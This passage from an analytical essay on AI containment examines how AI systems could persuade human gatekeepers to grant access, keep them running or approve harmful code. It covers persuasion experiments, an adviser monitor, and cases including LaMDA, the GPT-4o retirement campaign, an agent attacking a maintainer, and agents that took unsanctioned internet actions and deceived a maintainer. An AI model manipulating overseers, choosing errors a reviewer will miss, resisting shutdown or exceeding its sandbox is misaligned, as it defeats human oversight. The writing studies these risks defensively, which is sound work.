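If the objection is right and the reviewer ought to give way whenever they disagree with the system, the review does nothing, and an organisation that counts it as a safeguard is mistaken about how safe it is. The review adds something only if the reviewer has information that the system lacks, or if one of the two possible mistakes would do much more harm than the other. With odds of about ten to one in the system's favour, refusing is still the better choice when a wrong approval would do more than ten times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A change to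 the wording of an invoice wouldn't meet that threshold, but a standing connection to another network easily could, since refusing it would cause a delay and approving it could expose every machine on that network.

So deference is reasonable for most of the decisions an engineer makes in a day, but the few exceptions are hard to spot because they appear in the same window and often look much like the rest.

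### Errors that fall at random and errors that don't

If the billing company's system makes 10,000 requests and 1 in 200 is wrong, there are 50 bad requests. If the reviewer catches 30% of them, 15 are stopped and 35 go through.

The reviewer has read 10,000 requests to stop 15. At a minute each, that is about 167 hours of reading, or 11 hours for every error caught. Someone who handled 40 requests a day would see a bad one roughly once a week and catch one about every 17 working days. It is hard to stay alert when catches are so rare, and the reviewer may never find out about the 35 that went through, or learn from them.

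If all errors do similar harm, the company would do better to improve the system than the reviewer. Halving the system's error rate leaves 25 bad requests, so fewer would get through than before even if nobody checked. This is the strongest practical case for relying on good automation, and it holds for accidental errors even if the reviewer becomes careless as a result.

The calculation fails if something chooses which requests the system gets wrong. That could be the system itself, if it has an aim of its own, or an attacker who has planted instructions in the material it reads. Such a system might answer 9,999 requests correctly and be wrong only about the one that would give it a permanent outside connection. Its accuracy would be 99.99%, far better than before, but it would be much more dangerous, because accuracy counts every request equally and this one matters more than all the others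 together.

The reviewer's 30% catch rate is no more reliable as a guide, because it is an average over accidental errors, some glaring and some subtle. If half are glaring and the reviewer catches 55% of those but only 5% of the subtle ones, the average is 30%. A system that chose its errors deliberately would choose a subtle one, which the reviewer would miss 95% of the time. It would also have a good reason to be right about everything else, because a long run of correct answers makes the reviewer less vigilant, even without any persuasive language. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues followed this pattern on a small scale, with four correct answers followed by a false one.

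If a refusal has no consequences and the system can try again, a reviewer who stops 30% of its attempts to mislead them will stop three in a row less than 3% of the time. One confirmed attempt should therefore be enough to halt the work and start an investigation. But the reviewer would first have to recognise that it was deliberate. Participants who had watched an assistant argue for four wrong answers thought it was about as likely to be making errors as to have been instructed to mislead them. An engineer who finds one bad request among thousands of good ones has even less reason to suspect deception, and will probably report a bug.

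## Experiments on requests for access, choices and staying switched on

A gatekeeper has to decide whether to give a system something it has asked for, not just whether an answer is right, as people did in the deference experiments. A few experiments have put people in roughly the gatekeeper's position. In some, a robot asked people to let it into a building or to leave it switched on. In others, a chatbot with a hidden goal steered people towards a particular choice. All the participants could refuse, though none of them was guarding a real AI system.

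### A robot at a locked door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a small wheeled robot at the card-controlled doors of two Harvard University dormitories. A hidden operator drove it and chose its lines from a short script. The robot asked people who came to the door to let it in. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the name of an invented delivery company, and in others it stood inside and asked people to let it out. The study covered 108 people in 72 trials.

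| What the robot asked for | Who it asked | Trials | Helped | Did not help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, with no disguise | A person alone | 16 | 3 (19%) | 13 |
| Entry, with no disguise | A group | 14 | 10 (71%) | 4 |
| Entry, as a delivery robot | A person alone | 21 | 16 (76%) | 5 |
| Entry, as a delivery robot | A group | 10 | 8 (80%) | 2 |
| Exit | A person alone | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6 |

The residents had good reason to refuse. Signs at the doors told them not to let strangers follow them in, and less than a week before the study all students had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

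Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, but security may not have been their main reason, since many said they couldn't tell what the robot was for. When it carried cookies to deliver, which gave it an obvious purpose but didn't prove it had permission to enter, refusals fell from 81% to 24%. The delivery robot is the better comparison for containment, because a useful AI system nearly always has a plausible reason for its requests.

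Groups let the robot in much more often than individuals did, partly because any one member of a group can open the door. If each person had a 19% chance of doing so, a pair would open it about 34% of the time. Most of the groups were pairs, yet groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time, so being with others seems to have made people more willing to help. With only 14 groups, the size of that effect is very uncertain. The result doesn't count against requiring two people to agree before granting access, because under that rule either of them can block a request.

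In 15 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they had helped it. Some of these people may have thought of a bomb only afterwards, when the researchers interviewed them about their concerns. But a member of one group asked the right question before letting the robot in, which was whether it had a swipe card. The robot simply repeated its request, and the group let it in.

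People also hold doors for other people. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport staff into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The dormitory results may therefore reflect ordinary politeness at doors more than how people respond to robots.

Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020), in *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, tried something similar with employees, who are closer to gatekeepers than students are. The staff of a research building in Ghent carried security badges and had strict instructions to let nobody into the secured areas. A humanoid robot asked 20 of them to hold the door. Eight let it in, four challenged it and refused, and the rest ignored it. When the robot returned at lunchtime as a pizza courier, staff let it in on all of about a dozen occasions. The numbers are small, but they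 suggest that people can disregard a clear instruction when the visitor seems to be on an ordinary errand.

Novelty probably helped both robots. One Harvard student let the robot in only to share the video, a motive that would likely fade once such robots were common. Booth and colleagues also suspect that people would trust such a robot much less if they had heard of one causing a breach.

### A robot that asked to stay on

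A request to stay switched on appeals more directly to sympathy. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week's activities with a small humanoid robot and answering its questions about their preferences. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

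For 43 of them, the robot objected to being switched off and said it was scared. Thirteen of these people (30%) left it on, and the other 30 switched it off. Of the 42 people whose robot said nothing, one left it on. Among the 14 people who left it on, eight said they felt sorry for it and six said they did not want to act against its will. Colombatto and colleagues' quiz about populations could not test this kind of sympathy, which clearly changed what some people did here.

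The researchers also varied the robot's manner. It joked and talked about itself with half of the participants and was businesslike with the others. This made no reliable difference to how many people left it on. Among those who switched it off after it objected, people hesitated for 14 seconds on average if the robot had been businesslike and 6 seconds if it had been chatty. A few very slow people may account for much of that gap. Even so, giving laboratory staff a formal version of a system, one of the safeguards suggested by Kirk and colleagues' results, may not protect them from a sudden emotional appeal.

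Unlike in a real shutdown, nobody had told the participants to switch the robot off, and they lost nothing by leaving it on. Three of those who left it on said they did so because they had a free choice. The 30% figure therefore shows how often a plea can work when people have no reason to refuse it.

People tend to follow instructions to switch off or destroy a machine, even if it seems alive to them. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which every participant obeyed an instruction to destroy a small robot with a hammer. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robotic arm that had appeared to watch them sort screws for about two minutes. The students switched it off, but all of them described its last movement in human terms, and most of those who saw a normal shutdown spoke as if it had died.

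Some people may grant a robot's request even when a person has told them not to. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi studied this conflict in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (2024). According to Oberlender and Erel, people with positive attitudes to robots were more likely to grant the robot's request to stay on. An AI company's staff probably include many such people.

### An assistant that wanted more access than it needed

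Unlike the robots, which had only a few scripted lines, the language models tested in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) could answer objections and keep pressing. The researchers recruited 120 people online and paid them to make four decisions, each after a conversation of 9 to 11 turns with an AI assistant. Participants chose which of two candidates to hire, which of three funds to invest in, which plan to present to a company's board, and how much access to give a coding agent that was building a website.

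In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden goal. The coding agent, for example, tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home directory, the folder that holds all of a person's files. In the other two, the assistant only helped the user. The researchers included these honest assistants partly to keep people from assuming that every AI was trying to manipulate them.

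Some participants also had an adviser, a second language model that read the conversation as it happened. After each of the assistant's messages, the adviser could send the participant a private warning with a suggestion, or send nothing. It could not block or change anything.

Hidden-goal assistants got participants to make the targeted decision 65.4% of the time without the adviser and 30.4% of the time with it. The table shows how much this rate changed for each decision when the participant had an adviser, and when the assistant had details of the participant's personality and knowledge.

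| Decision | Change with an adviser (points) | Change with personal details (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | −45 | +3.7 |
| Access to files | −39 | −0.2 |
| Board pitch | −38 | +20.1 |
| Hiring | −19 | −18.8 |

Some people would have picked the weaker candidate or the wrong fund unprompted, and nobody made these decisions without an assistant, so the 65.4% does not measure persuasion alone. Comparing it with the 30.4% is more informative, because the two groups differed only in whether they had an adviser.

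None of the differences in the last column is statistically reliable. Each decision had only about 60 conversations with a hidden-goal assistant, and comparing one half with the other gives a margin of error of around 25 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from personal details. However, the researchers also found no benefit in thousands of simulated conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues found a very small one in political persuasion.

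The file-access decision is the closest of the four to containment. The participant controls something the system has asked for, and the request goes beyond what the job requires, as with the billing software that requests a standing connection. The adviser was effective here partly because it could point out that a website project does not need all of somebody's personal files. A fixed rule could catch the same problem without judging whether anyone was being manipulative.

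The hiring task had no fact of that kind. Two candidates have different strengths, and an honest consultant will raise doubts about both. The adviser often mistook these doubts for manipulation, and its effect on hidden-goal assistants was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### What false alarms cost

Having an adviser reduced successful manipulation by 35 points, but it also lowered the share of right decisions by 8.6 points on average when the assistant was honest. Half of the assistants in the experiment had hidden goals. Harmful requests would be much rarer in ordinary work, so an adviser would prevent less manipulation there and lead to more wrong decisions with honest assistants.

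Suppose, as before, that the billing company's system makes 10,000 requests and 1 in 200 is harmful. If the experiment's figures carried over, people without an adviser would approve about 33 of the 50 harmful requests. An adviser would prevent about 18 of those approvals but turn about 860 correct decisions into wrong ones, or nearly 50 for each bad approval prevented. The adviser would therefore be worth having only if a wrong approval did about 50 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. A company could reasonably use an adviser for requests about network access but not for routine edits.

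The actual harm may be smaller than this, because a spoiled decision isn't always a refusal. In the file-access scenario, participants whose adviser objected to an honest request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading the particular file the agent needed. An administrator who did the same would lose a few minutes and expose less. In the board-pitch scenario, the adviser led more people with an honest assistant to choose the better plan.

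The researchers ran a further 16,212 conversations in which language models also played the person making the decision. Two of the 14 scenarios closely resemble containment problems. In one, an AI system in a sandbox tries to get internet access from its safety operator. In the other, a researcher presses a safety reviewer to approve a model although three problems found in testing remain unresolved. Nobody has published results for these two scenarios with human participants.

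Across the main set of simulations, an adviser reduced the success rate of hidden-goal assistants from 34.7% to 12.3%. Weak advisers were nearly as effective as strong ones, with the assistants succeeding 13.5% of the time against weak advisers and 10.8% against strong ones. That would be useful for containment, since the models a laboratory trusts most may be less capable than the one it is testing. Advisers that explained their warnings worked much better than those that only announced a risk.

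But in these simulations, the models playing the decision-maker followed the adviser far more closely than the human participants did. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare advisers, not to estimate how easily people give in.

### Harmful advice that seemed helpful

A person without an adviser has to notice alone that an AI is steering them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people either shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision or problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

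In shopping decisions, people switched to a harmful option 61.4% of the time after talking to an assistant with a hidden goal, compared with 28.3% after talking to a neutral assistant. For personal problems, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. The hidden goal added roughly 30 points in both settings, though quite a few people made worse choices even with the neutral assistant. The paper's abstract gives different figures for the shopping decisions, 62.3% and 35.8%.

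A third version of the assistant had the hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. It was no more successful than the hidden-goal assistant without the list, and more people making shopping decisions mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (28.9%, compared with 13.2%). For personal problems, both figures were below 10%. The researchers hadn't asked about motives directly, so others may have had suspicions they didn't mention. Still, more than three-quarters of the people who talked to either hidden-goal assistant called it helpful. Training gatekeepers to recognise a list of tactics would do little against a system that succeeds without them.

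The researchers decided in advance which option was best. For shopping, the best option was fairly clear because it matched an invented customer's needs and budget. For personal problems, they relied on research into how people cope with stress. A participant could reasonably disagree with them about whether somebody should just vent after a quarrel, so changing one's mind on a question like that was not necessarily a mistake.

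### Whether warned shoppers resisted

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) avoided this problem by choosing at random which products to promote. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to pick a book to receive after the study. One book in five was secretly sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot built on one of five leading models.

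The last column below shows how well participants could identify the promoted books. Each person's score is the share of the books they named that were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| How people chose | Picked a sponsored book | Average identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
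| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Only 22.3% of people noticed any bias when the chatbot openly promoted books, and 14.6% did when it hid what it was doing. Hiding also cut the chatbot's lead over the search page from 39 points to 18, so a system that has to avoid suspicion may lose about half of its influence.

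The result for the warned group is the most discouraging for containment. The researchers told these participants that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored, yet more than half still chose one. The difference from the unwarned group was small enough to be due to chance. Orchinik and Rand's notice, by contrast, roughly halved the effect of political persuasion.

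The two results may differ because the shoppers had little reason to resist. A book sponsored at random is probably as good as any other, so a reader who knows about the promotion can sensibly buy it anyway. An administrator who learns that a system has been trying to get network access has a much better reason to refuse. The comparison between the warned and unwarned groups is also imperfect, because the researchers recruited the warned group a few weeks later.

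Participants did not care much about the choice either. When the researchers offered them a dollar instead of the book they had just picked, about two-thirds took the dollar, whether or not a chatbot had steered them. People who think a choice is worth less than a dollar are unlikely to examine advice about it closely.

People's choices were linked less to how warmly the chatbot praised the sponsored books than to how it treated the others, which it described briefly or with added reservations. This is only a correlation, but the same pattern may appear in requests for access. If the billing system argues for a standing connection, it may steer the administrator by saying little about the option of copying the records once. The administrator could ask a colleague to list the alternatives before reading the system's account of them.

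### What a closer experiment would need

The experiments with badge-holders in Ghent and with file access come closest to real containment. The badge-holders were employees with a real duty to refuse, but the robot barely talked to them. In the file-access experiment, people talked to a capable and persistent coding agent, but they were paid volunteers, and the scenario and its files were made up. People gave away real money in the experiment on charitable donations, but no more than a pound was at stake.

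Real gatekeepers know that a system under test may have bad aims, and they could lose their jobs over a bad approval, so they would probably refuse more often than these volunteers. But they see harmful requests far more rarely than people in these experiments did, and the system they face may be more capable than those the researchers used. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, so the 65.4% figure cannot be used to estimate how often a trained gatekeeper would fail.

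Researchers could get a better estimate by testing people who approve access for a living, as they do their usual work with a system they know. Most of the requests would be genuine, and researchers would add a few that looked harmful but could do no damage. Companies already test their staff similarly, with fake phishing emails. The researchers would also have to count refusals of genuine requests, since someone who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Some of the test requests should arrive as a form with no conversation, to show how much the system's arguments add. Others should come from a person for comparison, because people grant each other's requests too.

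Such a study would be large but feasible. If each engineer saw about one harmful request a week, as in the billing example, forty engineers would see about 200 in five weeks. If half of those requests came with a conversation, the study could reliably distinguish an approval rate of 50% from one of 30%, but not 35% from 30%.

Finding people for these experiments would be harder. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) calls for human experiments as the next step and notes that employees of leading AI laboratories are in high demand. It also predicts that reproducing the trust people place in AI at work will be difficult and may require long studies in real workplaces. Human persuaders are hard to arrange even online. When Jones and colleagues compared human and AI advisers, they had to move 66 people to the AI group because no human partner was available within three minutes.

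Researchers would also need to find out whether a system tries to persuade its gatekeeper without being told to. In all of the chatbot experiments here, researchers instructed the system to pursue the hidden goal, so the results show what a system can do with such a goal but not how often a system would have one. Testing whether a model refuses harmful actions would not answer this, because a model might refuse to do something harmful itself and still readily persuade a person to do it, as *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* notes.

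## People who acted for an AI outside the laboratory

People in the chatbot experiments knew they were taking part in a study and had little to lose. Outside the laboratory, a few people have acted for an AI system or with its encouragement, and some lost their jobs or their freedom. AI systems have also approached gatekeepers who had never agreed to deal with them but had to respond.

### An engineer who took LaMDA's side

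In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, a software engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing whether LaMDA, an unreleased system for building chatbots, used discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022), in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, reports that LaMDA brought up its rights and personhood while they were discussing religion, and that Lemoine decided to press further. He had always thought that one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics amounted to building mechanical slaves. LaMDA asked him whether a butler is a slave. Lemoine answered that a butler gets paid, and LaMDA replied that it needed no money because it was an AI. Lemoine said this apparent awareness of its own needs drew him in.

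In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document arguing that LaMDA was sentient. Two managers looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA, spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he saw as Google's unethical conduct, and went to the press. Just before he lost access to his account, he asked the 200 people on an internal mailing list to take care of LaMDA while he was away, but nobody answered. Google put him on leave in June and fired him in July for breaking its employment and data-security policies, as CNN (2022) reported.

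The story of the lawyer is less certain, because reporters had trouble reaching him or her and most of it rests on Lemoine's word. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports Lemoine's claim that LaMDA asked for an attorney and chose to retain this one after a conversation at Lemoine's house. Lemoine also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter once the lawyer began making filings, but Google denied this.

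Lemoine had no authority to release LaMDA, but he had access to the unreleased system and to confidential records of its conversations. He published a transcript and, by his account, let the lawyer talk to LaMDA. Babcock and colleagues had worried that an employee might act out of conviction in this way. The damage was limited because the people who could make decisions about LaMDA did not share his conviction.

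Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive, according to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022). Google had an obvious reason to make Lemoine look like an exception, and colleagues with milder suspicions might have kept quiet. Blaise Aguera y Arcas, one of the two managers who rejected the claim, wrote in the same month that he had increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent. He and Lemoine seem to have had similar impressions but drawn very different conclusions about what to do.

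Lemoine's existing beliefs probably explain part of the difference. He was an ordained priest, and he told Tiku that he had concluded as a priest, not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person, and had then tried to prove it by experiment. In the transcript that Lemoine published, he asked LaMDA whether he was right to assume that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. But when Tiku asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it answered no. Lemoine said this was because Tiku had never treated it like one.

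The simplest interpretation is that LaMDA's replies followed the lead of its user's prompts. If so, LaMDA was repeating Lemoine's own suggestion in more eloquent form, which could strengthen his belief even if the system had no aim of its own.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Lemoine acted almost alone, but thousands of people campaigned for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for its agreeable manner. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after protests. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

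A petition to keep GPT‑4o gathered more than 22,000 signatures (razomua.media, *Over 22,000 signatures to keep GPT‑4o*). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users were planning demonstrations outside OpenAI's headquarters. Some users tried to rebuild the model for themselves (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o 社群新聞稿 敬請轉發* (2026), a Chinese version of its press release, calls for OpenAI to restore access to GPT-4o, apologise and publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), also asked OpenAI to open-source it. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run it and its developer can no longer monitor or withdraw it, so publishing the weights of a system that needed containing would release it completely.

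People joined in for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts about the model's removal. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to it, 13% described depending on it for practical purposes, and 6% did both, while about two-thirds did neither. Many users objected to losing the right to choose which model they used, and one called its removal without notice a huge blow to business. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classed 11% of roughly 57,000 posts as about collective action and 10% as about users' rights and AI governance.

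*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the campaign was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. The counts of posts don't support such a simple reading. The same paper mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is plausible, since Kirk and colleagues found that people who talked to warmer models felt sadder when conversations ended. But the studies of the campaign analysed what users posted, not what GPT-4o had written to them, so they can't establish whether it encouraged anyone. People also defend products that can't talk, as in 1985, when Coca-Cola brought back its old recipe after customers protested.

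The campaigners didn't control any safeguards, but OpenAI could withdraw the model, which is a safeguard. OpenAI gave in the first time and kept GPT-4o available for another six months, saying that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to other models. The second time, it withdrew the model. A company withdrawing a model because it was dangerous would have a stronger reason to ignore such a campaign, but it might be unable to explain the danger publicly.

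### Two court cases

On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, who was 19, got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him at the Old Bailey to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

The court heard that in the weeks before the break-in Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with an AI companion he had created in the app Replika. He told it he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen, and its replies were admiring.

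The messages are well established, but it is unclear how much they influenced Chail. He wanted revenge for the massacre of Indian civilians by British troops at Amritsar in 1919, and he had already applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family. The judge found that he had had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. The chatbot therefore did not give him the idea. It may have made him more determined, or he might have gone to Windsor anyway.

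In the second case, even the chatbot's role is still an allegation. Suzanne Adams was 83 when her son killed her in Connecticut in August 2025. That December her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in California, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the son's delusion that people around him, including his mother, were plotting against him. The son also died, so nobody can ask him what he would have done without the chatbot.

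Neither man was in charge of a safeguard or acted to benefit an AI system. The cases are still relevant to containment because in each the chatbot is said to have agreed with something the man already believed or intended. An employee who privately thinks that a system deserves more freedom may need only encouragement to act, like the supporters who signed petitions after talking to an AI.

### An agent that attacked a maintainer

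Maintainers of open-source software decide whether to accept code from strangers, some of whom are now AI agents. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. A long post then appeared on the agent's website, attacking him by name and accusing him of gatekeeping.

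In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and that he had set this task aside to help beginners learn. He did not back down, and the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth including anyway.

The post had more success with other readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where people had linked directly to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. He was not a neutral observer, and he based the estimate on his impression without counting. Still, some people who could not approve the code were criticising the person who could. In the billing example, the engineer who argued a system's case over lunch put the same kind of pressure on the administrator.

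It is less clear that the agent acted on its own. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator came forward anonymously and said he had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He had given the agent a written personality that included strong opinions and an instruction not to back down. Shambaugh believes him, but nobody can question him properly while he is anonymous. 404 Media calls MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and points out that much of the supposed AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents, was plainly human.

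The operator could have checked the agent's post before it went out. According to his statement, which Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* preserves, when the agent told him about comments on its work, he usually told it to respond without asking him. He left it running for six days after it published the post. If his account is true, the agent did not have to persuade him of anything, because he had already stopped overseeing it.

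### The AISI incident of July 2026

The incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) involved an actual attempt to get harmful code approved. AISI's *Incident Report*, dated 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

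In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and tried to deceive a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public was also suspicious of the code and examined it in an isolated environment. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm.

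Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because much of the activity came from one agent and later agents used what it had left behind. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters meant to block cyberattacks. In several runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended limits.

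The faulty prompt only partly explains this behaviour, because in some runs the agents did the same with correct instructions. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people and not characters in a test, but the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

Unlike the hidden-goal assistants in the experiments, this agent was not told to manipulate anyone. AISI had only given it a cybersecurity exercise. In two other incidents that summer, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked real computer systems during tests. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that this incident differed because the agent relied mainly on deceiving people rather than exploiting technical weaknesses.

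Both this maintainer and Shambaugh refused, which is encouraging, but maintainers are used to bad code from strangers. They can usually take their time, and on a public project other people can see the request and object to it. An administrator who gets a request from a system that has worked well for months has less reason to be suspicious, and probably nobody else is watching. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

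The public record may also make gatekeepers look harder to fool than they are, because maintainers can report the malicious code they catch but may never find out about the code that fooled them. AISI has begun searching about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

### How often it happens in ordinary use

Estimating how common such influence is requires a large sample of conversations that weren't selected for being dramatic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give people false beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgements with the system's, or lead them to act against their own values, and called these outcomes disempowerment.

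The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. They also counted conversations with signs that harm had happened, such as a user describing something they had done based on a false belief, or regretting a message Claude had written for them.

| What the conversation contained | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
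| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user | about 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs had become distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 5,600 |

These rates are low, but chatbots have many conversations. At 100 million a day, a figure the researchers use for illustration, 0.018% would be 18,000 conversations a day.

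Rates this small are hard to measure accurately. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, those errors would make up more than half of the 0.018%. But people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and say so, and the researchers saw each conversation in isolation. They think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

None of these categories is the same as acting for an AI. Most of the regretted acts were personal messages, such as those to a partner or relative. The closest match is a group of about 50 conversations in which users had adopted elaborate false beliefs. The researchers list "AI consciousness and corporate abuse" among these beliefs, and some of the users were ending relationships, sending confrontational messages or preparing public announcements. The study gives no separate count of users who wanted to help an AI, but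 they must be a small fraction of an already small group.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1% of those on software development. This suggests that engineers who use a system only for work are at less risk than testers like Lemoine, whose job led him from questions about religious bias to conversations about the soul.

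Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average. Ratings were above average where people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average where they had acted and then expressed regret. A laboratory that asked its staff whether a system was influencing them badly could therefore expect little warning from those who had come to believe the system.

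### The system's influence and the person's own history

Lemoine's case shows that a technically trained employee, assigned to test a system, can take its side against his employer. It doesn't show how often that happens, because newspapers have little reason to profile engineers who test a chatbot and don't take its side.

News reports also make coincidence look like influence. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, about one person in ten worldwide. Many people who commit violent acts will therefore have used a chatbot beforehand, even if it had no effect on any of them. Investigators can learn from the messages what the chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it.

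Timing can help separate an AI's influence from a person's existing motives. Chail's motive predated his AI companion, which is good evidence that the companion was not its source, but doesn't rule out that the messages tipped him from planning into acting. Comparing people who used the same system also helps. Hundreds of Google staff used LaMDA and did not follow Lemoine, which suggests that something about him mattered. But that doesn't make LaMDA irrelevant, since he had worked at Google for years without taking up the cause of any other program.

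Sharma and colleagues found that signs of actual harm were more common among people who were vulnerable, emotionally attached to Claude or inclined to treat it as an authority. The correlation with harm was strongest for attachment and for treating Claude as an authority, but the causation could run either way. Lonely or distressed people may seek out a chatbot and be easier to influence, or long conversations with it may produce the attachment. The researchers also found that users usually took an active part. They asked Claude to confirm a belief, got the confirmation and built on it, and by the end it was hard to separate their contribution from Claude's.

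A court deciding who is to blame has to establish whether the AI system created a person's sympathy or the person already had it. An organisation planning containment has less need to, because a gatekeeper's approval does the same damage in either case. The organisation does need to know whether a different system would not have swayed the same person, since it can change the system more easily than it can change people.

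Changes of model could give better evidence on that question. When a developer replaces a warm model with a more reserved one for everybody at once, the timing doesn't depend on who is vulnerable, so a sudden fall in harmful conversations would suggest that the model was a cause. Sharma and colleagues had roughly this kind of data, from more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated over a year. Potential disempowerment rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released two new models. But the rise continued gradually over several months, and signs of vulnerability among users also increased. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started rating it, and the researchers could not tell which.

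## Protecting the gatekeeper

Nobody can tell in advance who will always refuse, so an organisation has to protect the gatekeepers it has. It can require several people to agree, and it can change what each of them sees before deciding. Researchers have tried versions of most of these measures, but hardly ever against an AI system that knew about the measure and was trying to get round it.

### How many people must agree

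Suppose each administrator at the billing company has a 5% chance of approving a harmful request after reading the system's argument for it. This figure and the others in this calculation are made up, because nobody has measured the real ones for trained gatekeepers.

If a request needs approval from all n administrators, and each independently gives in to a harmful request with probability p, the request succeeds with probability p<sup>n</sup>. For three administrators and p = 0.05, that is 0.0125%, or about one harmful request in 8,000. If any one of them can approve the request alone, it fails only when all three refuse, so the probability of a wrong approval is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, or 14.3%. Companies can easily end up with the second arrangement by accident, because they give several administrators the same permissions so that somebody is always available.

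The two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to agree before a critical action, gives 0.25% on the same assumptions.

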